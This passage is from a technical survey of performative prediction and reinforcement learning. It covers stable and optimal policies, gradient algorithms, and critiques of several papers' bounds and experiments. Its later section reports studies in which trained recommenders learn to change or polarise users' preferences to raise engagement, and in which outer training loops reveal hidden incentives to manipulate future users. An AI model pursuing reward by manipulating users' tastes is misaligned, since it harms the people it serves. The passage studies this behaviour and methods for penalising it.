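For a single parameter and smooth functions, the factor of 2 arises because $\theta$ determines the predictions and also shapes the data. The curvature of the risk has three parts. Changing only the predictor contributes at least $\alpha$, and changing only the data contributes at least zero, by mixture dominance. The interaction between the two changes counts twice and can subtract up to $\varepsilon\beta$ each time, so the curvature is at least $\alpha - 2\varepsilon\beta$.

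Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex, however strongly people react, for certain location-scale families, in which the model shifts or stretches the data in proportion to its parameters. The loss must also curve upwards enough as a function of the data. With squared error and an average rent of $1+\varepsilon\theta$, the curvature of the risk is proportional to $(1-\varepsilon)^2$, which is never negative. The risk is therefore convex even at $\varepsilon=1.5$, where retraining diverges.

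The following table compares the examples, for values of $\varepsilon$ at which they make sense.

| Example | Retraining converges if | Risk is convex if | Stable model is optimal if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent with average 1 + εθ and fixed spread | −1 < ε < 1 | always | a stable model exists |
| Rent with fixed average and spread εθ | always | always | ε = 0 |
| Biased coin | −1 < ε < 1 | ε ≤ ½ | ε = 0 |
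| Promotion with interest εθ | ε < 1 | ε ≤ ½ | ε ≤ ½ |

Convexity therefore makes the optimum easier to find, but it does not make the stable model a good substitute for it.

Miller and colleagues also compared the two kinds of solution in simulations. In a linear regression with a sensitivity of 0.01, gradient methods for finding a stable model came close to the lowest possible risk. At a sensitivity of 100 they made no progress, while methods for finding the optimal model did much better. Part of that difference comes from the choice of model. People's reaction shifts every outcome by the same amount, but the predictor has no constant term to account for the shift. With a constant term, the stable model would also be optimal.

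In the simulated bank, the methods that seek the optimum were significantly more accurate even at a sensitivity of 0.0001, which Miller and colleagues take as evidence that stable models are much worse. This is doubtful because, under the condition they state for this run, $\varepsilon\le\alpha/(2\beta)$, the tighter limit above is at most $L^2\varepsilon/(4\beta)$, or 0.000025 for $L=\beta=1$. The difference in accuracy probably reflects how far each algorithm had progressed in its search rather than a difference between the stable and optimal models.

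### The shortfall of a policy

For policies, Basu and colleagues split the shortfall into the two terms that the one-state example illustrated. Using the two-index notation, with $\pi_P$ for the optimal policy and $\pi$ for the deployed one, the shortfall is

$$V^{\pi_P}_{\pi_P}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}=\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_P}_{\pi_P}-V^{\pi_P}_{\pi}\big)}_{\text{environment shift}}+\underbrace{\big(V^{\pi_P}_{\pi}-V^{\pi}_{\pi}\big)}_{\text{ordinary improvement}}$$

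At a stable policy the improvement term is zero or negative, so the shortfall can't be larger than the shift term, which retraining ignores.

The shift term can be as large as the maximum possible return. Suppose there is one state and two clips, $a$ and $b$, and both give a reward of $\theta$ when the deployed policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$. The two clips always give the same reward, so every policy is stable. With $\gamma=0.9$, always playing $b$ has a return of 0 and always playing $a$ has a return of 10.

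Basu and colleagues limit the shift term by assuming that rewards and transitions change by at most $L_r$ and $L_P$ per unit of change in the policy. These constants play the part of $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$, but they measure changes in action probabilities instead of visits. Let $D$ be the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for any action in any state, and let no reward exceed $R_{\max}$ in size. Their formula for the difference between two performative values then implies

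$$\text{shift term}\ \le\ \frac{D}{1-\gamma}\left(L_r+\frac{\gamma L_P R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

A change in rewards matters in every period, which gives one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. A change in transitions adds a second such factor because a single wrong transition can affect all later rewards.

Basu and colleagues state the bound with $2\sqrt2$ times the average Hellinger distance between the two policies in the starting states in place of $D$. The Hellinger distance is another measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Their bound can't hold in general. If every episode begins in a dummy state where both policies act alike, their bound is zero, even though the policies may differ in all later states and produce very different environments. The version with $D$ avoids this problem because it covers every state.

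For $L_r=L_P=0.01$, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a stable policy falls short of the optimal one by at most 1, even if the two policies have nothing in common. The response of transitions contributes 0.9 of this bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 10, so the guarantee is useful. But with $\gamma=0.99$, the bound rises to 100, which equals the highest possible return. A long horizon can therefore make stability useless as a guarantee of performance, even if the environment hardly reacts to any one change in the policy.

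If retraining used a quadratic penalty, the improvement term can also add to the shortfall, by at most $\lambda/(2(1-\gamma)^2)$ according to Mandal and colleagues' argument.

### Learning, steering and the choice of target

Whether the optimum is worth pursuing depends on how much a company can change its users. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) introduces a measure of this, the company's performative power $P$. Each action the company could take, such as deploying a different predictor, would move each user's data some distance from what it is now. $P$ is the largest distance, averaged over all users, that any available action would produce.

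A company that only learns picks the best model for its present data, while one that also steers considers how each model would change the data. Suppose the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, and the company's power over its users, $P$, is the most that its choice of model can change the data. When the data responds to the deployed model, the learned model's average loss can rise by at most $LP$, and the optimal model's can fall by at most $LP$. Steering can therefore reduce the average loss by at most $2LP$ compared with learning alone. If the company has no power over its users, the best model for its present data is also performatively optimal.

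Hardt and colleagues study what determines this power in a model where people can change their features, at a cost, to get better predictions. A monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to individual users. Outside options reduce the power, because people leave when adapting costs more than the service is worth. Two companies that offer perfect substitutes have no power, much as two sellers of identical goods make no profit when they compete on price. Real services are rarely perfect substitutes, because users would lose their contacts or viewing history by switching. The result therefore probably understates the power of competing platforms.

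The main argument for stability is that a company with a stable policy can stop retraining, as Perdomo and colleagues point out, and doesn't need to know how people would react to policies it has never deployed. In the coin example, the stable model also gives pupils and teachers forecasts they can take at face value.

An optimal policy gives the best result on the objective the company chose, and when people react strongly, it can do much better than a stable one. Optimality is also a usable target when no single stable model exists, as with the school that offers help when the forecast is below ½. But finding an optimal policy takes extra experiments or a trustworthy model of how people respond. If the policy is not stable, keeping it also means not switching to another that looks better on the current data.

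When the environment reacts weakly to the deployed policy and the horizon is short, the bounds support settling for a stable policy, because there is little to gain from further experiments. When the reaction is strong, the bounds don't guarantee that the gain would be small. A video service whose cooking clips have declined over several rounds of retraining could promote them heavily again for a while and check whether interest recovers. Without such a trial, the service can't tell from its logs whether its own policy caused the lack of interest or interest was always low.

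## Algorithms that seek the optimal policy

The ordinary policy gradient doesn't reliably find the optimal policy. It treats rewards and transitions as fixed, so it can converge only to a policy that no small change would improve in the environment that policy has produced.

### What the ordinary gradient leaves out

In the one-state example from Mandal and colleagues, a policy that plays clip $a$ with probability $\theta$ receives a reward of $\tfrac12-\varepsilon\theta$ for playing $a$ and $\tfrac12+\varepsilon\theta$ for playing $b$. If these rewards stayed fixed, raising $\theta$ would change the expected reward per step at a rate of $-2\varepsilon\theta$, the difference between the two rewards. But raising $\theta$ also lowers the reward for $a$ and raises the reward for $b$, which adds $\varepsilon(1-2\theta)$ to the rate. The sum is $\varepsilon(1-4\theta)$, which is zero at the optimum,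 $\theta=\tfrac14$. At that point, with $\varepsilon=0.2$, the two terms are $-0.1$ and $+0.1$. The ordinary gradient includes only the first term, so following it leads away from the optimum.

Basu and colleagues derive the full gradient for any number of states. Let $\theta$ now stand for all the policy's parameters. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is the product of the probabilities of its starting state, its actions and its transitions. The performative value is the sum, over all trajectories, of this probability times the return $R(\tau)$. Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives

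$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log \Pr(\tau)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla R(\tau)\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so $\nabla\log\Pr(\tau)$ splits into one part for the policy's actions and one for the environment's transitions. Neither can affect rewards that came earlier. Leaving those out gives

$$\nabla V=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\Big[\underbrace{A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{usual term}}+\underbrace{\gamma V(s_{t+1})\,\nabla\log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{shift in transitions}}+\underbrace{\nabla r(s_t,a_t)}_{\text{shift in rewards}}\Big]$$

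Here $V(s)$ is the return from state $s$ onwards, and the advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much more the policy would earn by taking action $a$ in $s$ than it earns there on average.

For example, suppose an ordinary clip earns 1 and a sponsored clip earns 1.3. Viewers leave after any clip with probability $0.1+0.1\,\theta$, where $\theta$ is the share of sponsored clips. They react to the overall share, so in the logs they leave equally often after both kinds. At $\theta=0$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the usual term is $+1.58$ because sponsored clips earn more. The transition term is $-2.49$ because fewer viewers stay, so the full gradient is $-0.91$. A service that followed only the usual term would eventually show only sponsored clips, and its return would fall from 5.26 to 4.64.

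The formula that Basu and colleagues print weights the transition term by $A(s_t,a_t)$ instead of $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Read literally, the formula makes this term zero on average, because the advantage gives every next state the same weight, and when one next state becomes more likely, others become less likely by the same total amount. Chen and Huang give a derivative that includes the value of the next state, as above. Basu and colleagues' algorithm also avoids the problem, because it uses the return observed after each transition.

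### Using a model of the environment's response

The PePG algorithm deploys a policy, collects trajectories, estimates the three terms from them and takes a step along the gradient. The trajectories are enough to estimate the usual term. The other two terms require the derivatives of the transition probabilities and rewards with respect to the policy, and the service can't learn from one policy's trajectories how people would react to a slightly different policy. It therefore needs a model of the environment map.

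Basu and colleagues assume such a model for their most detailed results. The policy has one parameter for each state and action, and a softmax turns these into action probabilities. Each reward is proportional to the corresponding parameter, up to a limit, and the transition probabilities follow an exponential formula. Oddly, the learner can raise the rewards in a state without changing its policy, by adding 1 to every parameter there.

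Their lending example, where the bank's approval rate shifts later applicants' credit scores, uses a different model. The scores follow a normal distribution, and after each round their average moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a target that depends on the approval rate. The paper calls $\beta$ the performative strength, but $\beta$ affects only how quickly the scores react. Once the average has settled, it equals its target for any $\beta$ above zero.

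Basu and colleagues compare the best policy for the original population with the performatively optimal one, averaging over 20 runs with $\beta=0.5$, but they don't include a bank that retrains. A simpler example shows how retraining would compare with these two policies. Suppose a loan to the best applicant earns \$200, plus \$2.50 for every percentage point of applicants approved, because lending makes the town richer. A loan earns \$10 less for each percentage point the applicant ranks below the best.

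| Bank's method | Share approved | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Optimises once for the original population | 20% | \$30.00 |
| Retrains until stable | 26.7% | \$35.56 |
| Finds the performative optimum | 40% | \$40.00 |

In this case retraining recovers more than half of what the first bank loses by ignoring the town's response.

### What PePG guarantees

The convergence theorem bounds how far the best policy that PePG deploys over many rounds falls short of the optimum. Under the softmax model, the shortfall is at most a tolerance that shrinks with more rounds, plus an error of about $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ that doesn't shrink. Rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, so this error is half the largest possible difference between two returns. If rewards can't be negative, the error equals the largest possible difference, so any policy would satisfy the bound.

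For other smooth environments, the remaining error is of the order of

$$\frac{(1+C)\,(L_r+L_P R_{\max})}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $L_r$ and $L_P$ limit how much rewards and transitions respond, and $C\ge1$ measures how much more often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair than the current policy does. With both limits at 0.01, $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the expression is at least 4. For the same values, every stable policy is within 1 of the optimum, by the bound on the shift term. The definition also takes the largest value of $C$ over all policies, which is infinite for softmax policies because they can make any action arbitrarily rare. The bound is useful only if the parameters stay within a limited range.

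Basu and colleagues conclude that PePG gets closer to the optimum than retraining does, because its bounds are smaller than those earlier papers proved for retraining. But comparing upper bounds can't show which method performs better. Without further conditions, no gradient method is guaranteed to reach the optimum, since the performative value may have several peaks and the method may stop at a lower one.

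Their main experiment, which provides more direct evidence, used an 8-by-8 version of the grid world in which a follower can override the principal's moves. It set $\gamma=0.9$ and used one follower that reacted immediately and 100 trajectories per round. Over 1,000 rounds and 20 random seeds, PePG reached an average return of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied behaviour, reached about 11. Repeated retraining from samples stayed near 0. Mixed delayed retraining, which reuses data from several deployments, also did not improve notably.

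A return of 18 is hard to reconcile with this environment. The experimental description lists only costs, and the largest reward in the original grid world is 1, for reaching the goal. Even a reward of 1 at every step would give a return of only 10. The runs may have used a reward model in which rewards grow with the policy's parameters, but the paper does not explain the reported return. The experimental description also omits how PePG obtained the derivatives of the follower's response.

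The comparison also mixes several differences between the methods. Both retraining baselines used a quadratic penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, which can lower their return by up to 5 even in their own environment. Mixed delayed retraining was designed for environments that respond slowly, but the follower here reacts at once. The experiment didn't include an ordinary policy gradient without the two new terms, so it doesn't isolate their contribution.

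Repeated retraining settled almost completely. Mixed delayed retraining did so only occasionally, and PePG's policies kept changing through all 1,000 rounds. Basu and colleagues interpret this continued change as useful exploration, but it also means that PePG had not converged by the end. They describe the grid world as the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning.

### Trying slightly different policies

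Chen and Huang deploy nearby policies and compare their returns, so they don't need a model of how the environment responds. Their Frank-Wolfe algorithm is called "zeroth-order" because it uses only values of the objective, not a formula for its derivative.

1. Draw $N$ random directions $u_i$. A direction raises some action probabilities and lowers others, so that the changes in each state add up to zero.
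2. For each direction, deploy $\pi+\delta u_i$ and $\pi-\delta u_i$ for a small $\delta$, let the environment react to each, and measure both returns.
3. Multiply each difference in return by its direction and average the results. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the gradient estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{S(A-1)}{2N\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat V^{\pi+\delta u_i}_{\pi+\delta u_i}-\hat V^{\pi-\delta u_i}_{\pi-\delta u_i}\Big)u_i$$

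4. In each state, find the action with the largest entry in $\hat g$. Move the policy a fixed fraction of the way towards the one that plays this action as often as allowed.

Both indices change together in step 2, so the differences already include people's reactions. In the one-state example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, suppose the service currently plays $a$ with probability 0.10. Deploying 0.11 gives a reward of 0.51716 per step, and deploying 0.09 gives 0.51476. Dividing the difference of 0.0024 by 0.02 gives a slope of 0.12, which is exactly $\varepsilon(1-4\theta)$. The service can calculate this slope without knowing why the rewards changed.

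Noise can hide such a small difference. If each clip earns either 0 or 1, the service needs about 87,000 clips under each policy just to make the standard error as small as the difference. Deploying 0 and 0.2 instead makes the difference ten times as large, so the service needs only a hundredth as many clips. The slope is still exact here because the reward is quadratic, but in general a wider comparison estimates the slope less accurately. It also exposes viewers to larger changes.

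The theorem's guarantee requires a number of policy evaluations that grows like $1/\epsilon^4$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed shortfall. Halving the shortfall requires 16 times as many evaluations. Each evaluation must also be four times as accurate, which usually takes 16 times as much data, so the total data needed grows about 256-fold.

### When a flat gradient means the optimum

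Following a gradient finds the optimum only if the algorithm can't stop anywhere else. Chen and Huang prove a property called gradient dominance for an objective that adds an entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$, so that each step earns $r-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For any two policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$,

$$V^{\pi_1}_{\pi_1}\le V^{\pi_0}_{\pi_0}+\frac1D\max_{\pi}\big\langle\nabla V^{\pi_0}_{\pi_0},\,\pi-\pi_0\big\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\pi_1-\pi_0\|^2$$

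The middle term measures how steeply the value rises in the best direction from $\pi_0$. If the value doesn't rise in any direction, this term is zero, so $\pi_0$ is optimal as long as $\mu$ isn't negative.

The constant $D$ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state, and the theorem requires it to be positive. If $D$ is zero, the gradient can be zero at a policy that earns nothing, as in the survival chain, where the policy never reaches the second step. $D$ is guaranteed to be positive if every episode has a positive probability of starting in each state. With ten equally likely starting states and $\gamma=0.9$, each state accounts for at least 1% of the discounted time.

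The constant $\mu$ is positive only if the entropy bonus outweighs the environment's response. If only rewards respond, and they respond linearly, the condition becomes

$$\lambda\ \ge\ \frac{4\,\varepsilon_r\sqrt{A}}{D^3(1-\gamma)}$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the sensitivity to changes in action probabilities. For ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_r=0.01$, $\lambda$ must be at least 800 even if $D$ has its largest possible value of 0.1. The entropy bonus can then exceed 1,100 per step, while rewards never exceed 1, so the optimal policy chooses its actions almost uniformly at random.

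If transitions also respond to the deployed policy, increasing $\lambda$ helps only up to a point, because the bound on the harm from shifting transitions grows with $\lambda$ too. In the same example, the transition sensitivity must stay below about 0.0000007.

The one-state example shows how much the entropy bonus can change the optimal policy. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the condition for the guarantee is $\lambda\ge11.3$. At $\lambda=11.3$, the optimal policy for the regularised objective plays $a$ with probability 0.496 and earns 0.501 per step, barely more than the stable policy's 0.500. The true optimum earns 0.525. The condition is unnecessary here, since the performative value has a single peak even without an entropy bonus.

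The bonus creates another difficulty because its gradient becomes infinite as an action's probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang prove that an optimal policy keeps every action's probability above some positive minimum. Their algorithm searches only among policies whose action probabilities never fall below a lower limit, where the gradient is bounded and small perturbations in either direction still give valid probabilities.

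### A test that begins at a stable policy

Chen and Huang tested their algorithm in a simulation with five states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The reward for an action is the probability with which the deployed policy takes it, and the transitions also depend on that policy. Both their algorithm and repeated retraining started from the uniform policy, which is stable. Retraining stayed there, while the new algorithm improved both the regularised and the ordinary return over 401 rounds.

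The paper mentions no repeated runs and shows the returns only as curves, but the main values follow from the formulas.

| Policy | Ordinary return | Return with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|
| All four actions equally often | 5.0 | 18.9 |
| One action about 92% of the time | 17.1 | 20.6 |
| One action always | 20.0 | 20.0 |

The second row is the optimum with the entropy bonus. The gradient is also zero at the uniform policy, because all actions and states are equivalent there. That policy is worse than the optimum, so $\mu$ must be negative and the guarantee doesn't cover this experiment. The algorithm could still leave the uniform policy because it moves towards the action with the largest estimate, however small that estimate is.

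With $\lambda=0.5$, the entropy bonus also makes retraining roughly halve any small departure from the uniform policy. Without the bonus, retraining from a policy that slightly favoured the same action in every state would switch to that action entirely and reach the highest possible return, 20. The experiment does show that a stable policy can perform poorly, but retraining stays at this one because of the bonus.

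### Earlier methods for predictors

Research on predictive models has produced more efficient ways to learn how people respond. *How to Learn When Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which uses differences between past deployments to estimate the part of the gradient that comes from people's response. The method assumes a form for the data distribution, such as a normal distribution whose mean depends on the model.

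For the rents with a fixed average of 2 and a standard deviation of $0.5\,\theta$, two deployments are enough to learn that the standard deviation grows by 0.5 per unit of $\theta$. Adding the effect of this growth to the ordinary gradient gives $2(\theta-2)+0.5\,\theta$, which is zero at the optimal estimate, 1.6. Chen and Huang note that, in general, the method converges to a point where the gradient is zero, which need not be the optimum.

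A learner can also fit a complete response model first, then optimise within it. Miller and colleagues do this for location-scale families, using data from a set of trial deployments. This requires fewer deployments, but the result depends heavily on the form of the model. Suppose a service tries low levels of promotion and finds that interest in cooking clips is 0.8 times the promotion level. The fitted model predicts a profit of 30 at the maximum level of 10. If interest actually stops growing at 4, the service loses 10 at that level, and its best choice is level 5, with a profit of 7.5.

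Bandit methods need less knowledge of how the environment responds to deployment. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and observes only the result of its choice. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the data set produced by each deployment to evaluate other models too. Suppose the deployed model has a loss of 0.20 and another model has a loss of 0.35 on the same data. If the second model's own effect on the data can lower its loss by at most 0.10, its loss would be at least 0.25, so the learner never has to deploy it. Such methods can search for the global optimum without a convex objective, but they may still require a great many deployments when the model has many parameters.

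### When the environment is people

Chen and Huang's simulation required 802,000 policy evaluations, two for each of 1,000 directions in each of 401 rounds. The experiment took under two hours on a laptop. If each evaluation instead meant deploying a policy and waiting a week for people to react, testing one policy at a time would take more than 15,000 years. Testing 2,000 at a time on separate groups of users would still take almost eight years.

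Parallel groups also capture only part of the response. Video makers adapt to what the service shows its whole audience, so they would hardly notice a change that affects one viewer in 2,000. To learn how they react, the service has to change the policy for a much larger share of its users.

Each perturbation is an experiment on the people it affects. Some viewers get a feed that the service considers worse, and some loan applicants are refused loans that the current policy would have granted. The lower limit on action probabilities would also force a bank to sometimes lend to applicants who are almost certain to default and turn away those who are almost certain to repay. If a trial policy drives people away for good, the learner can't undo the damage by returning to the old policy.

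PePG replaces much of this experimentation with a response model, but the service still has to obtain that model. Past policy changes can provide some evidence without further experiments on users, if the service can separate the effects of those changes from the effects of anything else that changed at the time.

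## How an optimal policy can gain by making users easier to satisfy

A policy can have a high performative value because it gives people what they want or because it makes them easier to satisfy. The value does not distinguish between the two, so an algorithm that finds the optimal policy may find one that achieves its high value mainly by changing its users.

### Serving tastes and changing them

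Suppose a video service chooses between narrow content (endless variations on one theme, say) and varied content. It can't tell its users apart, so it shows everyone the same share $\theta$ of narrow content, and a fraction $0.2+0.6\,\theta$ of users comes to prefer it. A narrow clip earns 1 from these users and nothing from the others. A varied clip earns 0.7 from the others and nothing from those who prefer narrow content. If a fraction $x$ of users prefers narrow content, the average reward per clip is

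$$\theta x+0.7\,(1-\theta)(1-x)$$

| Feed | Original tastes (20% prefer narrow) | Tastes after an all-narrow feed (80% prefer narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| All varied | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| All narrow | 0.20 | 0.80 |

An all-varied feed leaves tastes unchanged, so its performative value is 0.56. The all-narrow feed's performative value is 0.80, and the value of every mixture is lower, so the all-narrow feed is performatively optimal.

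Switching from all-varied to all-narrow raises the reward by 0.24. If tastes stayed as they were, the switch would lower it by 0.36, from 0.56 to 0.20, but the change in tastes adds 0.60. In Basu and colleagues' terms, the improvement part is negative and the whole gain comes from the shift in the environment.

By then, 80% of users get the kind of content they prefer under either feed. The all-narrow feed earns more only because a satisfied user of narrow content is worth 1 to the service instead of 0.7. Even a tiny difference would be enough: if narrow clips earned 0.71, the all-narrow feed would still be optimal, with a value of 0.568. The service would gain 0.008 per clip, while the feed's value measured by users' original tastes would fall from 0.56 to 0.142.

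Even with personalisation, the service would still have an incentive to narrow users' tastes. If it gave all users what they originally preferred, it would earn an average of $0.2\times1+0.8\times0.7=0.76$ per clip, but it would earn 0.3 more per clip from each user whose taste it changed from varied to narrow.

### Which training procedures find the gain

Repeated retraining doesn't optimize for this gain. A service with an all-varied feed estimates from its logs that narrow clips would earn 0.20, while varied clips earn 0.56, so it keeps the feed. The service can still end up with an all-narrow feed if it starts close enough to one, but it never accepts a lower reward now to change its users later.

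The algorithms that seek the performative optimum aim at the gain but can miss it. Adding a little narrow content to the all-varied feed lowers the performative value, which doesn't exceed 0.56 again until about 77% of the feed is narrow. A method that takes small steps uphill would therefore stay at the all-varied feed, while a company that tried very different feeds would find the better one.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can find the gain if tastes change within an episode. Suppose an episode is a whole subscription, and in each period the probability that a user prefers narrow content moves a fifth of the way to $0.2+0.6\,\theta$. An all-narrow feed then earns 0.20 in the first period, 0.32 in the second and 0.42 in the third. Its reward per period passes the all-varied feed's 0.56 in the sixth period, and its total reward is higher after twelve periods. The all-narrow feed has the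 lower return with a discount factor of 0.8 (2.33 against 2.80), but the higher return with a discount factor of 0.9 (5.86 against 5.60). To find this gain, the learner needs only enough data on what users click on after a long run of narrow clips, and no concept of taste.

A company can also find the gain by testing each feed on a separate group of users and keeping the one with the higher reward. It keeps the all-varied feed if it compares the groups after one period, but the all-narrow feed if it compares their rewards in the sixth. By then each feed is earning its reward from users it has already changed, so the test compares performative values.

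### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues studied how a change in the training procedure alone can lead a learner to pursue such gains after previously ignoring them. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner acts as if the incentive were absent. The incentive to change tomorrow's users is usually hidden from a learner that maximises only its next reward. They tested whether an outer loop, a second procedure that selects among learners, would lead learners to act on this incentive.

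The outer loop was population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate.

The first two tests were simple. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. In the second test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the present reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that maximises only its present reward should never cooperate, although constant cooperation earns 0 per round and constant defection earns −½.

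Simple gradient learners without an outer loop almost always behaved as intended. When population-based training with a large population served as the outer loop, the learners often gave up present performance for future gains. An inner learner compares two actions in the same situation, whereas the outer loop compares whole learners, each in the situation its own past actions created. A learner that consistently cooperates scores better than one that consistently defects because it benefits from its own earlier cooperation.

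Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, also revealed the incentive, without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards. It had mostly tried cooperating right after cooperating, so its estimates attributed the previous action's reward to the current one.

A third experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing users a type of article always increased their interest in it, and users who liked the top article used the service more. The recommender was a small neural network, and every ten steps the outer loop selected among 20 copies of it for accuracy. Over 20 runs, accuracy rose faster with the outer loop. The user base and users' interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall.

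A more accurate recommender might change its users more with or without the outer loop, so Krueger and colleagues also compared systems at the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, systems with the outer loop changed their users more than those without it. Below 60%, they changed them less, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues built the simulated users' reactions into the experiment, so it is evidence about training procedures and leaves open how easily a recommender can change real readers.

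A proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners among several copies of the environment, so a learner that invests in changing its users leaves the benefit to the next learner. This brought behaviour close to normal in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### A recommender that polarises its users first

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies reinforcement learning within an episode. The recommender makes 30 suggestions to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with click probabilities of 40% for the left-wing source and 10% for each of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes such a user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This assumption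 simplifies an empirical finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

A right-wing suggestion lowers the recommender's immediate expected clicks by 0.3, because it replaces a left-wing one. With 20 suggestions still to come, it increases total expected clicks if it raises their click probability by more than 1.5 percentage points.

The Q-learning recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the episode testing the user's reactions to left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom it could not polarise, what they liked. The same phases appeared with simulated users it had not been trained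 on.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected preferences. This test separates influence that looks deliberate from side effects. The all-narrow feed also meets it, because the same learner would choose the all-varied feed if users' tastes were fixed.

However, a simple policy that suggested sources at random for the first ten steps, and then always used the source with the best average, earned about as much as the polarising one. The experiment therefore doesn't show a large gain from polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans consider the result a further reason for concern, since training kept converging on the polarising policy although a safer one did about as well. As in the news simulation, the users changed only in the way that their designers had specified.

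### Penalising changes in taste

A company could try to predict such changes before deployment and train its recommender to avoid them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a three-step method.

1. Train a model on logs from earlier recommenders to infer users' preferences from their choices and predict how those preferences develop.
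2. Use the model to simulate what users would choose, and come to prefer, under a new recommender.
3. Score the chosen items again by baseline preferences, which are those the users would have had under some development that the designer considers safe.

If $u_t$ stands for the preferences that the recommender brings about at step $t$, $b_t$ for the baseline preferences, and $r(u)$ for the value of the chosen item to someone with preferences $u$, the penalty is

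$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(u_t)-r(b_t)\big]$$

A large penalty means that users value the items mostly because the recommender has changed their tastes. With the original tastes as the baseline, the penalty for the all-narrow feed is $0.80-0.20=0.60$ per clip, which is the part of the reward that comes from changing tastes.

Carroll and colleagues used two baselines: the user's initial preferences, and the preferences the user would have developed under a recommender that picks items at random. The random recommender was a rough substitute for having no recommender. Training then maximised the sum of three equally weighted scores, one based on the preferences that the recommender brings about and one based on each baseline.

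They tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that are easier to satisfy with the available content. These users were also more predictable in some regions of taste than in others, which gave the recommender an incentive to shift them toward the more predictable regions. The following scores are episode totals for a recommender trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
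|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender drove users' preferences into one region. It achieved the highest engagement, but with items that users would not have valued under their initial preferences. With the penalty, preferences stayed much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which was lower than for the recommender that maximised immediate engagement.

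The penalised recommender in the last row also has a drawback, in that its choices suited users' initial preferences better than their current ones. A score based on initial preferences keeps rewarding old favourites after the user's tastes have changed.

A company can't observe preferences directly, so the method depends on the user model. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders on a learned model instead, the penalised one still scored better on the sum of the three measures, 15.5 compared with 3.4. The learned model overestimated how well the unpenalised recommenders would do but still ranked them below the penalised ones. These results assume that the designer knows roughly how preferences translate into choices. The simulated users' preferences changed, but Carroll and colleagues note that they designed the setting to reward manipulation and that real users may react differently.

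### How the baseline decides the result

In the narrow-content example, much depends on the baseline. If half the catalogue is narrow, a random recommender shows narrow clips half the time, and 50% of users come to prefer them.

| Preferences used for scoring | All varied | All narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Those that the feed brings about | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Original preferences | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 0.35 | 0.50 |
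| Sum | 1.47 | 1.50 |

With only the original preferences as baseline, the all-varied feed has the higher sum, 1.12 to 1.00. With only the random baseline, the all-narrow feed has the higher sum, 1.30 to 0.91, and a stronger penalty does not reverse this. With both baselines, the all-narrow feed's sum is slightly higher. If only a fifth of the catalogue were narrow, the sums would be about 1.60 for all-varied and 1.32 for all-narrow, so a service could change which feed has the higher sum by buying different videos.

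Neither baseline is neutral. An earlier recommender or years of advertising may have shaped users' initial preferences. A random recommender is also an unusual experience, since few people choose films at random.

### Whose preferences should count

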